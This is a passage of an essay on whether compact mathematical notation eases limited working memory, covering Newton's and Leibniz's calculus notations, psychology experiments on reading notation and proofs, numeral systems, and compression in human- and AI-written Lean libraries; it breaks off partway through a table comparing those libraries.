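The calculus is a much better test of notation, because Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented it independently and wrote it differently. Its two main operations undo each other. Differentiation finds how fast one quantity changes compared with another, and integration adds up a great many tiny pieces.

Newton thought of quantities as flowing in time. He called the speed at which x flows its fluxion, and later wrote it as ẋ. He often worked with diagrams instead of this notation. In *How Writing Changes Mathematical Thought*, an interview in Quanta Magazine, the historian David Dunning points out that Newton's *Principia* opens with definitions and axioms in the style of Euclid and does not introduce symbolic calculus.

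Leibniz based his calculus on small differences and their sums. He wrote dx for a tiny difference in x, and dy/dx for the ratio of a tiny difference in y to one in x. For sums, he first wrote *omn.*, short for the Latin *omnia*, "all", but in October 1675 he replaced it with ∫, a long S for "sum". In a 1678 letter to the mathematician Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, he wrote that signs help discovery most when they express the nature of a thing briefly and, as it were, picture it, because they then greatly reduce the labour of thought. He also hoped for a wider language of signs, and predicted that once it was complete, people would have nothing left to do but be happy.

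Suppose y = (x² + 1)⁵, and we want to know how fast y changes compared with x. It helps to call the bracket u. If x increases by a tiny amount dx, then x² increases by 2x dx + (dx)². When dx is a thousandth, (dx)² is only a millionth, so both men would ignore it. The change in u is therefore 2x dx. Similarly, the change in u⁵ is 5u⁴ times the change in u.

| Step | Leibniz | Newton |
|---|---|---|
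| Name the bracket | u = x² + 1 | u = x² + 1 |
| Find how u changes | du = 2x dx | u̇ = 2xẋ |
| Find how y changes | dy = 5u⁴ du | ẏ = 5u⁴u̇ |
| Combine them | dy = 10x(x² + 1)⁴ dx | ẏ = 10x(x² + 1)⁴ẋ |
| Divide | dy/dx = 10x(x² + 1)⁴ | ẏ/ẋ = 10x(x² + 1)⁴ |

The two columns match line by line. When x is 1, both give 160, so y is growing 160 times as fast as x. (I have used modern brackets in both columns, although Newton drew a line over an expression instead.)

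Most of the saving comes from substituting u for x² + 1, which both notations allow. Without it, a person would have to expand (x² + 1)⁵ to get x¹⁰ + 5x⁸ + 10x⁶ + 10x⁴ + 5x² + 1, differentiate each term, and then notice that the result equals 10x(x² + 1)⁴. With a power of 50 instead of 5, the expansion would have 51 terms.

The notations differ more in what people have to remember when they take shortcuts. If x flows at a steady speed, a user of Newton's notation can set ẋ equal to 1 and leave it out. The last line becomes ẏ = 10x(x² + 1)⁴, which is shorter than Leibniz's version, but the reader has to remember that x flows steadily. This is easy in mechanics, where nearly every rate is a rate in time, and physicists still use dots for such rates. It is harder when y depends on several variables and the rate could be taken with respect to any of them.

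Leibniz's notation names both quantities. Its best-known short cut, the chain rule, looks like cancelling fractions:

dy/dx = dy/du × du/dx

Written this way, the rule doesn't show where to evaluate each derivative, so the reader has to remember. At x = 1, u is 2, so dy/du is 5 × 2⁴ = 80, and multiplying by du/dx = 2 gives 160. A reader who used 1 for both x and u would get 10.

Integration shows the advantage of keeping dx on the page. To find

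∫ 2x(x² + 1)⁴ dx

a person can again write u = x² + 1, so that du = 2x dx. The problem becomes ∫ u⁴ du, and the answer is u⁵/5, or (x² + 1)⁵/5, plus any constant. Now suppose that the 2x is missing, and the problem is ∫ (x² + 1)⁴ dx. It is tempting to give the same answer, but dx equals du/2x, not du. Anyone who writes out the substitution will find a stray 2x and see that it doesn't work. The person then has to multiply out the bracket, which gives x⁹/9 + 4x⁷/7 + 6x⁵/5 + 4x³/3 + x.

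Newton could do the same substitution by writing 2x(x² + 1)⁴ẋ as u⁴u̇. But someone who had already set ẋ to 1 would no longer have it there as a reminder. Newton also tried several signs for integration, including a small stroke over the letter and a box, but none caught on.

### Where cancelling gives the wrong answer

Leibniz's signs look like fractions, and readers who treat them as fractions everywhere will make mistakes. The second derivative, written d²y/dx², is the rate at which a rate changes. By analogy with the chain rule, someone might expect this:

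d²y/dx² = d²y/du² × (du/dx)²

In the example, the right-hand side is 20u³ × 4x², or 80x²(x² + 1)³, but the correct second derivative is 80x²(x² + 1)³ + 10(x² + 1)⁴. At x = 0, cancelling gives 0 instead of 10.

The mistake arises because d²y stands for different quantities in the two fractions. In d²y/du², u increases in equal steps, and in d²y/dx², x does. When x increases in equal steps, u = x² + 1 does not, and the missing term accounts for this. Newton's dots are less misleading here, because differentiating ẏ = 5u⁴u̇ gives ÿ = 20u³u̇² + 5u⁴ü, which shows the extra term. Leibniz's notation also produces this term if one differentiates dy = 5u⁴ du instead of cancelling.

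A stranger example involves three quantities. Suppose x + y + z = 0. If z stays fixed and y goes up by 1, x has to go down by 1, so the rate of x against y is −1. The same is true of y against z with x fixed, and of z against x with y fixed. Using the curly ∂ that later mathematicians introduced for rates of this kind:

∂x/∂y × ∂y/∂z × ∂z/∂x = (−1) × (−1) × (−1) = −1

The product of the three rates is −1 for any three quantities linked by one smooth equation, as long as all three rates exist and none is zero. Cancelling them like fractions would give +1, but each rate is taken with a different quantity held fixed, and the symbols do not show which.

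Users of Leibniz's notation therefore don't need to remember the chain rule or the rule for substitution, but they do need to remember when not to trust the notation. For most calculations this trade-off is worthwhile. But the advantage over Newton's notation is smaller than people often suggest, and it depends on the problem.

### How Leibniz's notation spread

Leibniz published his calculus in 1684, but Newton's dot notation did not appear in print until the 1690s. The brothers Jakob and Johann Bernoulli worked out the method from Leibniz's difficult articles. Johann taught it to the Marquis de l'Hôpital, whose 1696 textbook was the first on the subject, and later to Euler, who wrote the textbooks that the next generations used. So Leibniz's notation had a head start, and exceptionally able mathematicians taught it. Euler might have used Newton's notation if Johann Bernoulli had learned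 the calculus from Newton.

Newton thought the choice of signs mattered little, or at least found it useful to say so during his dispute with Leibniz over who had invented the calculus. In a draft from the Newton Project's *Unarranged fragments, mostly relating to the dispute with Leibniz*, he describes Leibniz's method as hardly different from his own except in names and symbols. He also mentions sending the mathematician John Wallis an explanation with "prickt letters", meaning dotted ones, in 1692. A critic argued that Newton could not have had the calculus earlier because his letters and the *Principia* contained no dots, and in another draft in the collection Newton replies that he had taught the method without them.

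British mathematicians kept to Newton's dot notation through the eighteenth century, while on the Continent Euler, Joseph-Louis Lagrange and Pierre-Simon Laplace produced a large body of work using Leibniz's d's. In 1812, Charles Babbage, John Herschel, George Peacock and other Cambridge students founded the Analytical Society to bring the Continental methods to Britain. Babbage joked that it stood for "pure D-ism" against the "Dot-age" of the university. Babbage, Herschel and Peacock published a translation of a French textbook by Sylvestre Lacroix in 1816. The next year Peacock became an examiner and set questions in Leibniz's notation, so students who wanted high marks had to learn it. According to Dunning, the change was complete by the middle of the nineteenth century.

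### Did the notation hold Britain back?

The traditional explanation for the decline of British mathematics is that its mathematicians stayed loyal to a poor notation. This explanation has some merit. Some of the most important work on the Continent was on quantities that depend on several others, such as the height of a vibrating string, which depends on both the time and the position along the string. Newton's dot can show the rate of change in time, but it does not show which quantity the rate is measured against when there are several. Leibniz's notation has its greatest advantage in such problems, and they are also where Britain fell furthest behind.

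But Britain would have been at a disadvantage even if the two notations had been equally good, because most new work was in Leibniz's notation, which people who knew only Newton's had trouble reading. Hobbes's complaint that few people could read the symbols applies here too. If the Continent had used dots and the British had used dy/dx, British students might have been just as frustrated. The case is better evidence for the harm of using a different notation from everyone else than for the harm of using a worse one.

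The effect of notation is hard to separate from other causes. War with France made it hard to exchange books and ideas just when the students were calling for change. Academies in Berlin, St Petersburg and Paris paid Euler and Lagrange to do research, and Britain had nothing similar. Dunning accepts that people could "play with" dy/dx in ways that Newton's notation did not encourage, but gives more weight to Leibniz's collaborators and to the place of mathematics in English universities. British students also had experience with symbols in general. In 1797, St John's College, Cambridge, set its students a problem full of nested expressions, which Høyrup reproduces.

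British mathematics flourished after the reform, but peace, new textbooks and new examinations came at nearly the same time as the new notation, so the recovery does not show how much the notation mattered either.

Some historians also doubt that the decline was so steep. In his 1989 history of the Newtonian calculus in Britain, Niccolò Guicciardini describes an active tradition with achievements of its own. He also finds reformers well before 1812, including mathematicians in Scotland and at the military schools. Robert Woodhouse of Cambridge used Leibniz's notation in a book published in 1803. Judith Grabiner argued in 1997 that mathematicians on the Continent learned a good deal from Colin Maclaurin's *Treatise of Fluxions* (1742), the best-known British book in Newton's tradition. If these historians are right, there was less of a decline to explain by notation.

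I think the notation probably made some difference, mainly in problems with several variables and in how easily people could learn from one another. There is no good way to tell from the history how much difference it made.

### Advances without much new notation

In the third century BC, Archimedes found areas and volumes that students now find by integration. For example, he proved that the area between a parabola and a straight line across it is four-thirds of the area of a certain triangle inside it. He had no integral notation and had to find a special argument for this shape. With the notation, an ordinary student can do an example in one line. The area between the curve y = 1 − x² and the horizontal axis is the integral of 1 − x² from −1 to 1, which is 4/3, and the triangle has an area of 1.

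Archimedes estimated how many grains of sand would fill the universe, and Wolfram (2000), in *Mathematical Notation*, gives the result as about 10⁵¹. Greek numerals could not easily express such a number, so Archimedes used words. He called numbers up to a hundred million the "first" numbers, used a hundred million as the unit of the "second" numbers, and went on in the same way. In this system 10⁵¹ is a thousand units of the "seventh" numbers. The abstraction makes the number quite easy to keep in mind, with hardly any notation. Wolfram also points out that Copernicus had no algebraic variables and that Kepler mostly did without them.

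Non-Euclidean geometry, which appeared in the early nineteenth century, required a new assumption rather than new notation. One of Euclid's assumptions amounts to saying that through a point not on a given line, there is exactly one line parallel to it. For two thousand years people tried and failed to prove this from his other assumptions. Mathematicians eventually assumed something else and explored what followed. Aenugu includes this among the historical cases as an example of people giving up a fruitless search and changing the problem. That seems a fair description, but the difficulty was in taking the new assumption seriously, not in writing it down. It can be stated in one sentence, and mathematicians went on using the old words "line" and "angle".

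A concept can also survive without its original notation. In 1879 the German mathematician Gottlob Frege published a new system of logic in a notation unlike any mathematicians had used before. Logicians adopted many of his ideas, but hardly anyone used his notation.

### What a list of successes can show

Aenugu lists eight historical cases: Fourier series, complex numbers, Descartes' geometry, group theory, eigenvectors, logarithms, positional numerals with zero, and non-Euclidean geometry. In each, people ran into a difficulty that a new abstraction resolved. All eight were successes, which limits what the list can prove.

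New notations often failed. In 1559 Jean Borrel replaced the plus and minus signs, which were already in use, with P and M, and chose new signs for powers. Petrus Ramus invented others in 1560. According to Høyrup, Borrel's book left no obvious traces and Ramus's had no following. A list of the notations that proved useful would look the same whether every notation had succeeded or only one in ten had.

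| | Important advance | Little or no influence |
|---|---|---|
| New compact notation | Descartes' algebra, Leibniz's calculus | Dardi's fractions, the signs of Borrel and Ramus |
| Little new notation | Archimedes' areas, the *Principia*, non-Euclidean geometry | Mostly unrecorded |

To find out whether compact notation makes an advance more likely, we would need to count both the successful and the failed attempts, with and without such notation. Failures without it are the hardest to count, because few people who got stuck, invented no notation and gave up wrote about it, and historians have had little reason to look for them.

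Single cases can still answer narrower questions. Descartes' own words show that memory was a reason he wanted short symbols, and Archimedes' work on areas shows that people could reach some results of the calculus without its notation. But we can't observe how eighteenth-century mathematics would have developed if Euler had used dot notation. Separating the effect of a notation from the effects of teachers, wars and examinations requires an experiment that gives similar people the same problem in different notations.

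## Experiments on how people read and use notation

Experiments that compare notations can show whether a notation lightens the load on a reader, but not that limited memory led anyone to invent it, because the participants learned their signs at school, long after other people had invented them. Most of the experiments also use puzzles or school mathematics, so extending the results to research mathematics takes some guesswork.

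### Sums with a second task

In 1978 the psychologist Graham Hitch studied how people add numbers such as 325 and 46 in their heads. People broke the sum into steps, and the longer they had to remember a digit before writing it down, the more often they got it wrong.

Fürst and Hitch (2000) tested which parts of addition need memory by giving people a second task to do at the same time. Participants added pairs of three-digit numbers while repeating a word aloud, which prevents silent rehearsal. The repetition led to more mistakes when the numbers disappeared before participants had finished, but made little difference when the numbers stayed in view. A harder second task, which required people to keep switching between two sequences, caused mistakes even when the numbers stayed in view, especially in sums with several carries.

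So writing a sum down relieves people of remembering the numbers, but they still have to carry digits and keep track of the steps. This fits Descartes' advice to put on paper whatever needs no immediate attention. The result is weaker evidence for compact notation, because numbers written out in words would also have stayed in view. To test the notation itself, an experimenter has to keep the same information in view and change only how it is written.

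### Rules built into the objects

Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, did something close to this with the Tower of Hanoi. They disguised the puzzle as a story about a waitress moving three objects between three places, and reversed the usual order of sizes. There were three rules:

1. Move only one object at a time.
2. Move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
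3. Move only the largest object in a place.

Eighteen students each solved three versions. In one, the objects were oranges on plates, and the students had to remember all three rules. In another, the objects were rings on poles, and the largest ring on a pole was always at the top, so nobody could break the third rule. In the last, the students stacked full cups of coffee. A small cup on top of a larger one would spill the coffee, and nobody could move a cup with another standing on it, so the students had to remember only the first rule.

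The students solved the coffee version faster than the oranges version, with fewer moves and mistakes. The rings version came in between, although the difference between it and the coffee version was too small to rule out chance. All the mistakes broke rules that the students had to remember. They had recited these rules twice without error before starting, but still broke them while thinking about something else.

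Zhang and Norman suggest that checking rules in the head uses up memory that people need for planning. They also noticed that students used a good strategy more often with coffee cups. The strategy is to get the smallest object into its final place first, which leaves only three moves. Students did this in 16 of the 18 games with coffee, but in only 11 with oranges and 10 with rings. The cups may have made the strategy easier to see, which would have helped even a person with memory to spare.

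Another of their experiments fits the memory explanation less well. Thirty-six students solved versions in which the objects were ranked by size, position or colour. The students could see which of two objects was larger, but they had to memorise that red outranked green and green outranked yellow. Even so, results for colour and size did not differ reliably. Position gave faster solutions and fewer mistakes than either, so where people had to look mattered more here than whether they had an extra fact to remember.

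Some notations work in a similar way to the coffee cups. In Leibniz's calculus, for example, writing out dx can show that a substitution has failed. In *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems*, Zhang and Norman (1995) apply the same approach to numerals, examining how the signs on the page interact with what the reader has in mind. They mention in their 1994 paper that 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII. This is true for modern readers, but they have had years of practice with Arabic numerals and almost none with Roman numerals.

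Fractions and decimals make a fairer comparison, since students learn both. Liu and Braithwaite (2023) found that undergraduates added more accurately with decimals but multiplied more accurately with fractions. It is easy to see why:

| | Decimals | Fractions |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65 | 1/4 + 2/5 = 5/20 + 8/20 = 13/20 |
| Multiply | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 | 1/4 × 2/5 = 2/20 = 1/10 |

Neither fractions nor decimals are better for everything, as with Newton's dots and Leibniz's d's. To add two fractions, a person has to find a common denominator and convert both, but to multiply them, a person only has to multiply the numerators and the denominators. Decimals are simple to add, but multiplying them requires keeping track of the decimal point.

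### Spacing

The equation a + b × c + d = a + c × b + d is true whatever numbers the letters stand for, because b × c equals c × b. But someone who wrongly did the additions first would read it as (a + b) × (c + d) = (a + c) × (b + d), which is usually false. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, used equations like this to find out whether spacing affects the way people read algebra. Sometimes they put the multiplied letters close together, which matches the order of operations. Sometimes they put the added letters close together instead:

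a+b   ×   c+d   =   a+c   ×   b+d

Spacing has no meaning in the rules of algebra. Fifty-one students took part, and the analysis left out seven who did poorly even with ordinary spacing. The students read a reminder in the instructions to multiply before adding, and after each equation they saw a tick or a cross showing whether they were right. Each equation stayed on the screen until they answered, with no time limit.

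When the answer depended on the order of operations, the remaining 44 students were right about 94% of the time with helpful spacing and 55% of the time with misleading spacing, where guessing would have given 50%. All but one of them did better with helpful spacing on these equations. When the answer was the same whichever operation came first, spacing changed accuracy by only two percentage points, so it is unlikely that the odd layout just distracted students or made the letters harder to read.

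Landy and Goldstone got similar results when they drew ovals around parts of the equation without changing the spacing. They got a weaker effect when they replaced the letters with longer expressions, some of which looked alike. People tended to group similar expressions, and 18 of 30 students did better when this grouping matched the order of operations, while five did worse.

People usually leave less space around a multiplication sign than around a plus sign, and many typesetting programs do the same, so readers can see which parts belong together before they think about the order of operations. This saves effort, but it may have little to do with storage in memory, because the students could look back at the equation as often as they liked. A notation may succeed because it is easy to process visually, which would support Wolfram's suggestion that some structures are easier for the brain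 to handle for reasons other than the number of items.

Several later studies found the same effect in children and adults, but Closser and colleagues (2023) did not. They gave 174 undergraduates arithmetic problems online. The students got 94% right with either kind of spacing, and were slightly slower with the helpful kind, at 5.6 seconds per problem against 5.4. Everyone solved the problems in the same order, so the order may explain some of the difference.

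The largest recent test partly supports the original result. In *Spatial biases in arithmetic* (Sroka, Obidziński and colleagues, 2026), 201 adults solved 200 problems such as 3 × 4 + 8, choosing from four answers. One wrong answer was always the result of doing the operations in the wrong order, here 36. People were faster and more accurate when the spacing was helpful, and chose the wrong-order answer more often when it was misleading.

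In a poster about the same experiment, *Spatial Biases in Arithmetic*, Obidziński, Sroka and colleagues (2025) report that spacing accounted for 29% of the variation in response times, after setting aside the other factors in the analysis, but only 10% of the variation in accuracy. When they left out 25 people who had got fewer than a quarter of the answers right in at least one condition, the effect on response times grew to 42%, but the effect on overall accuracy disappeared.

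The effect on accuracy still matters, because leaving out the outliers removes the people whom spacing affected most. According to Sroka and colleagues, the outliers were nearly always right with helpful spacing and nearly always wrong with misleading spacing. But a minority of people produced most of the average effect, whereas almost everyone in the 2007 experiment showed it. That experiment used letters and longer expressions, which are harder, and exaggerated the spacing more. For most adults doing easy sums, misleading spacing seems to slow them down without leading to a wrong answer.

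### How experts get round the limit

Experts can take in far more at a glance than the usual estimates of working memory suggest. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed chess positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to set up the pieces from memory. The positions came from real games and had about 25 pieces. On the first attempt, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others.

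Chase and Simon concluded that the master had an ordinary memory but had learned thousands of common patterns. For example, a master remembers a castled king with its rook and three pawns as one chunk, while a beginner has to remember five separate pieces. Random positions contain hardly any familiar patterns.

In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled several studies and found that strong players do slightly better on random positions too, perhaps because a few familiar patterns occur by chance. In the original experiment, the master seemed to recall more chunks than the other players, as well as bigger ones. Gobet and Simon attributed the extra chunks to the method. Chase and Simon had used pauses to mark the boundaries between chunks, but players also paused to pick up another handful of pieces.

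Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) trained a student known as S.F. to remember sequences of digits. At first he could repeat seven, an ordinary span. After about 230 hours of practice over a year and a half, he could repeat 79. S.F. was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record time for the mile. Each group had three or four digits, and he combined three or four groups into a larger one. When the experimenters switched to letters, his span fell back to about six.

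S.F. could not have held all 79 digits in working memory, even as chunks. In 1995 Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts have a "long-term working memory". On this theory, people who know a subject well can store new material from it in long-term memory within seconds. They then only have to keep a few cues in mind to recall the rest.

The best evidence for the theory comes from interruptions. Chess masters who do another demanding task straight after seeing a position still remember most of it. If they kept the position in mind as a handful of chunks, the task should wipe it out. People who are interrupted halfway through a story also understand it about as well as others do, and need only a moment to resume. Gobet has objected that the theory is too vague to yield firm predictions. He and Simon instead explained expert memory by large learned patterns with blanks that a player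 can quickly fill in.

On either account, working memory has a fixed limit, but practice can let people handle much more of a particular kind of material. Practice let S.F. repeat eleven times as many digits, but no more unrelated letters than before. Saying that mathematicians can think about only four things at once is therefore misleading unless one adds that each can be a large body of theory. The limit mainly affects beginners, and experts when they meet something new.

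This strengthens one part of the argument about notation, because thousands of people can share a notation and build on one another's patterns, whereas S.F. needed hundreds of hours to learn a private code for digits. It weakens another part, because if experts can get round the memory limit, the limit gives them less reason to find short signs. The people most likely to invent notation may have been among those who needed it least for material they already knew.

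The chess experiments may also explain why Wolfram's 307-step proof is so hard to take in. Its lemmas are mostly unfamiliar, so a mathematician reading them may be like a chess master looking at randomly placed pieces. If so, people might get better at reading such proofs by studying many of them, but only if the same patterns recur.

### Reading proofs

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock studied how experts follow an argument. They recorded the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University. Each participant read six short arguments on a screen and decided whether each was a valid proof.

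Three of the arguments contained clear mistakes. The longest of these, at nine lines, relied on the claim that any number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does too. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians rejected this argument, but only 55% of the students did.

The mathematicians disagreed about the other three. Five of the 12 rejected a proof that earlier researchers had used as their example of a correct one, and they split six to six on another argument. Some objections were about style, but one mathematician pointed out that it was unclear which definitions of the logarithm and the exponential function the author was using. Another thought the argument was probably valid but complained of assumptions "sort of hidden under the hood". So one specialist may be able to follow a short proof that another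 cannot, depending on how much each expects the author to spell out. Twelve people from one department are too few to say how common such disagreements are.

The students and mathematicians spent similar amounts of time on the formulas, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words between them, so formulas took up 55% of the students' reading time and 45% of the mathematicians'. The students also paused longer each time they looked at a formula, for 433 milliseconds on average compared with 343 for the mathematicians. Longer pauses usually mean harder mental work. In a 1973 experiment by Gould, people searching a display for letters they had memorised paused longer on each letter when they had more to remember.

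The students may therefore have found the formulas harder to process, as Hobbes would have expected, but they also seem to have neglected the logic. Inglis and Alcock mention a study by Österholm (2005), in which undergraduates understood an introduction to group theory better when it used only words than when it also used symbols. This is evidence against the idea that compact notation makes hard mathematics accessible to everyone.

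The mathematicians also looked back more. They moved between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students, and nearly all of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. In the nine-line argument, they were especially likely to go back a line and return when the later line needed an unstated reason. They seem to have been working out the missing reasons. Readers who can keep only a little in mind and use the page to store the rest would also be expected to move this way, but eye movements alone can't show how much anyone was remembering.

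Filling gaps in a proof seems to help readers understand it, and is not just a habit of readers who already understand. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) trained students to explain each line of a proof to themselves as they read. The students focused more on the logical connections and understood the proofs better.

In a survey by Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014), 92% of mathematicians agreed that they commonly skim a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas before reading it line by line. Skimming would be a sensible way to cope with limited memory, because knowing the outline makes the details easier to organize. But in the Loughborough experiment, half of the mathematicians' reading time had passed, on average, before they first looked at the last line. One of them said afterwards that she usually scanned a proof first, although her eye movements showed that she had not done so in the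 experiment.

A proof of a few lines may be too short to need skimming, so Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, recorded experts reading entire research papers. They again found no evidence of skimming. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, compared how people read when told to check a proof and when told to understand it, and found negligible differences. People may still form an outline as they read, or remember skimming papers they decided not to read. But mathematicians' accounts of how they read are not reliable evidence of what they do, and the same caution applies to historical accounts of how notation helped someone think.

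Readers also rely on conventions that make no logical difference. *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* (Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which Mirin and Dawkins showed mathematicians familiar rules and proofs in an unusual order, to see whether they would object. Mathematicians generally expect the right-hand side of an equation to expand on or explain the left. Writing 3x + 9 = 3(x + 3) therefore suggests factoring, while reversing the equation suggests multiplying out the bracket.

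A proof checker can verify an equation in either direction, but a reader who sees it written the wrong way round may have to work out what the author was trying to do. Boguraev and colleagues tested four language models on the ten examples from those experiments. In nine of them, the models assigned a higher probability to the usual order than to nearly all the alternatives, and this mostly held when the researchers reworded the examples or replaced the variables with emojis. Language models seem to have learned some of the habits that make human proofs easier to read, which a program that searches for proofs using only the rules of logic lacks.

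## Measuring compression in number systems and proof libraries

If a small working memory shaped mathematics, number systems and proof libraries should show signs of it. They provide a fairer test than a list of historical successes, because researchers can measure every language in a sample or every theorem in a library, including the unremarkable ones.

### Number words and their length

There are several ways to write thirty-eight. The table shows how many different signs each system needs for the numbers from 1 to 99, and how many signs the average number takes:

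| System | Thirty-eight | Signs to learn | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tally | 38 strokes | 1 | 50 |
| Roman | XXXVIII | 5 | 4.0 |
| Positional | 38 | 10 | 1.9 |
| A separate sign for every number | one sign | 99 | 1 |

The system in the last row, which nobody uses, marks one end of a trade-off between the number of signs to learn and the number to write. The four extra signs in Roman numerals cut the average length from 50 signs to 4. Adding 89 signs to the ten digits would shorten the average number by less than one sign. In positional notation, the place of a digit shows whether it counts ones, tens or hundreds, so the same ten digits can write any number, whereas Roman numerals need new letters for 500 and 1,000.

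Spoken numbers involve the same trade-off. In *How communicatively optimal are exact numeral systems?*, Cathcart, Rubehn and colleagues (2026) give the example of 25, which is *ni jū go* ("two ten five") in Japanese and *tjugo fem* in Swedish. The Swedish version is a word shorter, but Swedish speakers have to learn a separate form for each multiple of ten.

In 2020 Yang Xu, Emmy Liu and Terry Regier studied a different trade-off, between a number system's simplicity and its precision. Kayardild, an Australian language, has words for one to four and a single word, *muthaa*, for everything larger. This system is easy to learn but not very precise. According to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), systems with a few approximate words, or with exact words only for small numbers, come close to the best possible balance. But English and Mandarin can both name every whole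 number exactly, so precision can't explain the differences between them.

Milica Denić and Jakub Szymanik (2024) compared vocabulary size with numeral length for the numbers from 1 to 99 in 128 languages. They used a program to evolve artificial number systems until it could no longer shorten the numerals without adding vocabulary. The human systems were at or near this limit.

Some very strange artificial systems are also at the limit of efficiency. *Recursive numeral systems are highly regular and easy to process* (Prasertsom, Silvi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that expresses 18 as 25 − 7, 20 as 5 × 4, 21 as 3 × 7 and 22 as 25 − 3. It is as efficient as a human language by this measure, so vocabulary and length can't be the whole explanation. The averages depend on how often people use each number. Denić and Szymanik assumed that use falls with the square of the number, which puts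 more than three-quarters of the weight on 1 and 2. With these weights, even tally marks average only about three strokes per number.

Prasertsom and colleagues instead measured how regular each system was, using the size of the smallest set of rules that could generate its numerals. They also measured how much information it took to produce or understand each numeral. None of 10,000 randomly generated systems beat the human ones on both measures. The researchers then used a program to search for better artificial systems with the same basic number words and numeral lengths as real languages. Of 127 human systems, 121 did at least as well as the best ones it found. This suggests that learning matters, because a child who knows the rule for 43 can work out 44.

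Cathcart and colleagues doubt that languages are so efficient. They count irregular forms as extra vocabulary, since English speakers have to learn *thir-* and *fif-* as well as *three* and *five*. In Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, the form of 7 begins with *s* in 17 and with *h* in 27, and the neighbouring sounds don't explain why. Many of the 52 languages in their sample were "decisively less efficient" than expected, although the researchers admit the distances from the limit are small and hard to interpret. Some irregularities are accidents of history, such as the Ukrainian word for 40, *sorok*, which originally meant a bundle of 40 pelts.

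Efficient numerals can also arise without human speakers. In *Learning Efficient Recursive Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Andrea Silvi and colleagues describe simulated agents that developed number systems through trial and reward. The systems came close to the best balance between a small vocabulary and short numerals, though the agents worked within a grammar that the researchers supplied.

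Working memory probably has little to do with how number systems balance vocabulary size against numeral length. Japanese numerals below 100 have at most three words, which most adults can hold in mind, so speakers have no pressing need for shorter ones. Vocabulary takes up long-term memory, and shorter numerals save time however much the listener can remember.

### Written length and unpacked length

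Proof libraries have a similar trade-off, because each definition or lemma is one more name to learn. Suppose someone defines powers of x by repeated squaring:

x² = x · x

x⁴ = x² · x²

x⁸ = x⁴ · x⁴

Each definition has a written length of 2, the number of factors on its right-hand side. Its unpacked length is the number of x's left after replacing every name with its definition. This is 2 for the first definition, 4 for the second and 8 for the third, and it is more than a million by the twentieth.

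The big savings come from definitions that use an earlier one more than once. Suppose each definition instead multiplies the previous power by x, as in x³ = x² · x and x⁴ = x³ · x. The lines are just as short, but each adds only one x, so twenty definitions give an unpacked length of 21.

In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured the written and unpacked lengths of about 460,000 entries in Mathlib. They counted written length in tokens, the separate words and signs of Lean code. A typical entry had about 50 to 120 tokens, whether it rested on a few layers of earlier entries or on nearly 300. The unpacked length roughly doubled with each layer, as it does in repeated squaring. The longest entry, a theorem in algebraic geometry, unpacks to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

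That figure exaggerates how much mathematics the theorem contains, because unpacking copies out a lemma's whole proof every time another proof cites it. Computing x⁸ by multiplying one x at a time takes seven multiplications, but reusing x² and x⁴ reduces that to three. Similarly, Lean checks each lemma once, so neither a person nor a machine has to go through 10¹⁰⁴ steps.

Aksenov and colleagues argue that most of formal mathematics would not compress as well as Mathlib. With names for ten, a hundred, a thousand, ten thousand and a hundred thousand, a person can write any number up to 999,999 using at most 54 signs, nine for each power of ten and nine for the ones. Arbitrary strings of letters are much harder to shorten because the order of the letters matters. The researchers proved that even a far larger supply of names shortens the hardest strings by no more than a fixed factor. Mathlib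 compresses more like the numbers than like these strings. Aksenov's team concludes that people work in the parts of mathematics where definitions help, because this "suits our minds and supports our inherent laziness".

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) shows how quickly the number of provable statements can grow. If a program joins statements in pairs, and repeats this with the results, ten statements lead to about 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. No computer can explore them all as the number keeps growing, so a machine also has to choose which statements to explore.

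The steady written length looks more like a limit on the reader, although 50 to 120 tokens is far more than anyone can hold in mind as separate items. People who maintain a library also have other reasons to keep entries short, since short entries are easier to find, reuse and repair.

In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that the most popular entry has 89,936 others depending on it, whereas a typical theorem depends directly on only 21 entries and none depends on more than 522. They attribute this pattern to the human mind, reasoning that people can't handle more premises in a single proof. But a proof of 100 tokens is too short to cite thousands of results, whoever writes it. Lean also adds 74% of the links automatically, for example to work out what a plus sign means for a particular kind of number, so an entry's author supplies about seven links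 on average. That figure is weak evidence for a memory limit like Miller's seven, because it averages entries of very different lengths and a reader can deal with the links one at a time.

### Libraries written by AI

Comparing these libraries with machine-written ones should be more informative, because a language model can process far more than four items of text at once. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared Mathlib with two other human-written libraries and four that AI systems wrote with little human review.

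| Library | Main author | Inline claims per theorem | Private entries | Doublings when unpacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 | 1.1% | 73 |
| CSLib | People | 0.31 | 4.1% | 42 |
| PhysLib | People | 0.64 | 3.4% | 201 |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 17.2% | 115 |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 14.0% | 166 |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 18.7% | 74 |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 37.1% | 95 |

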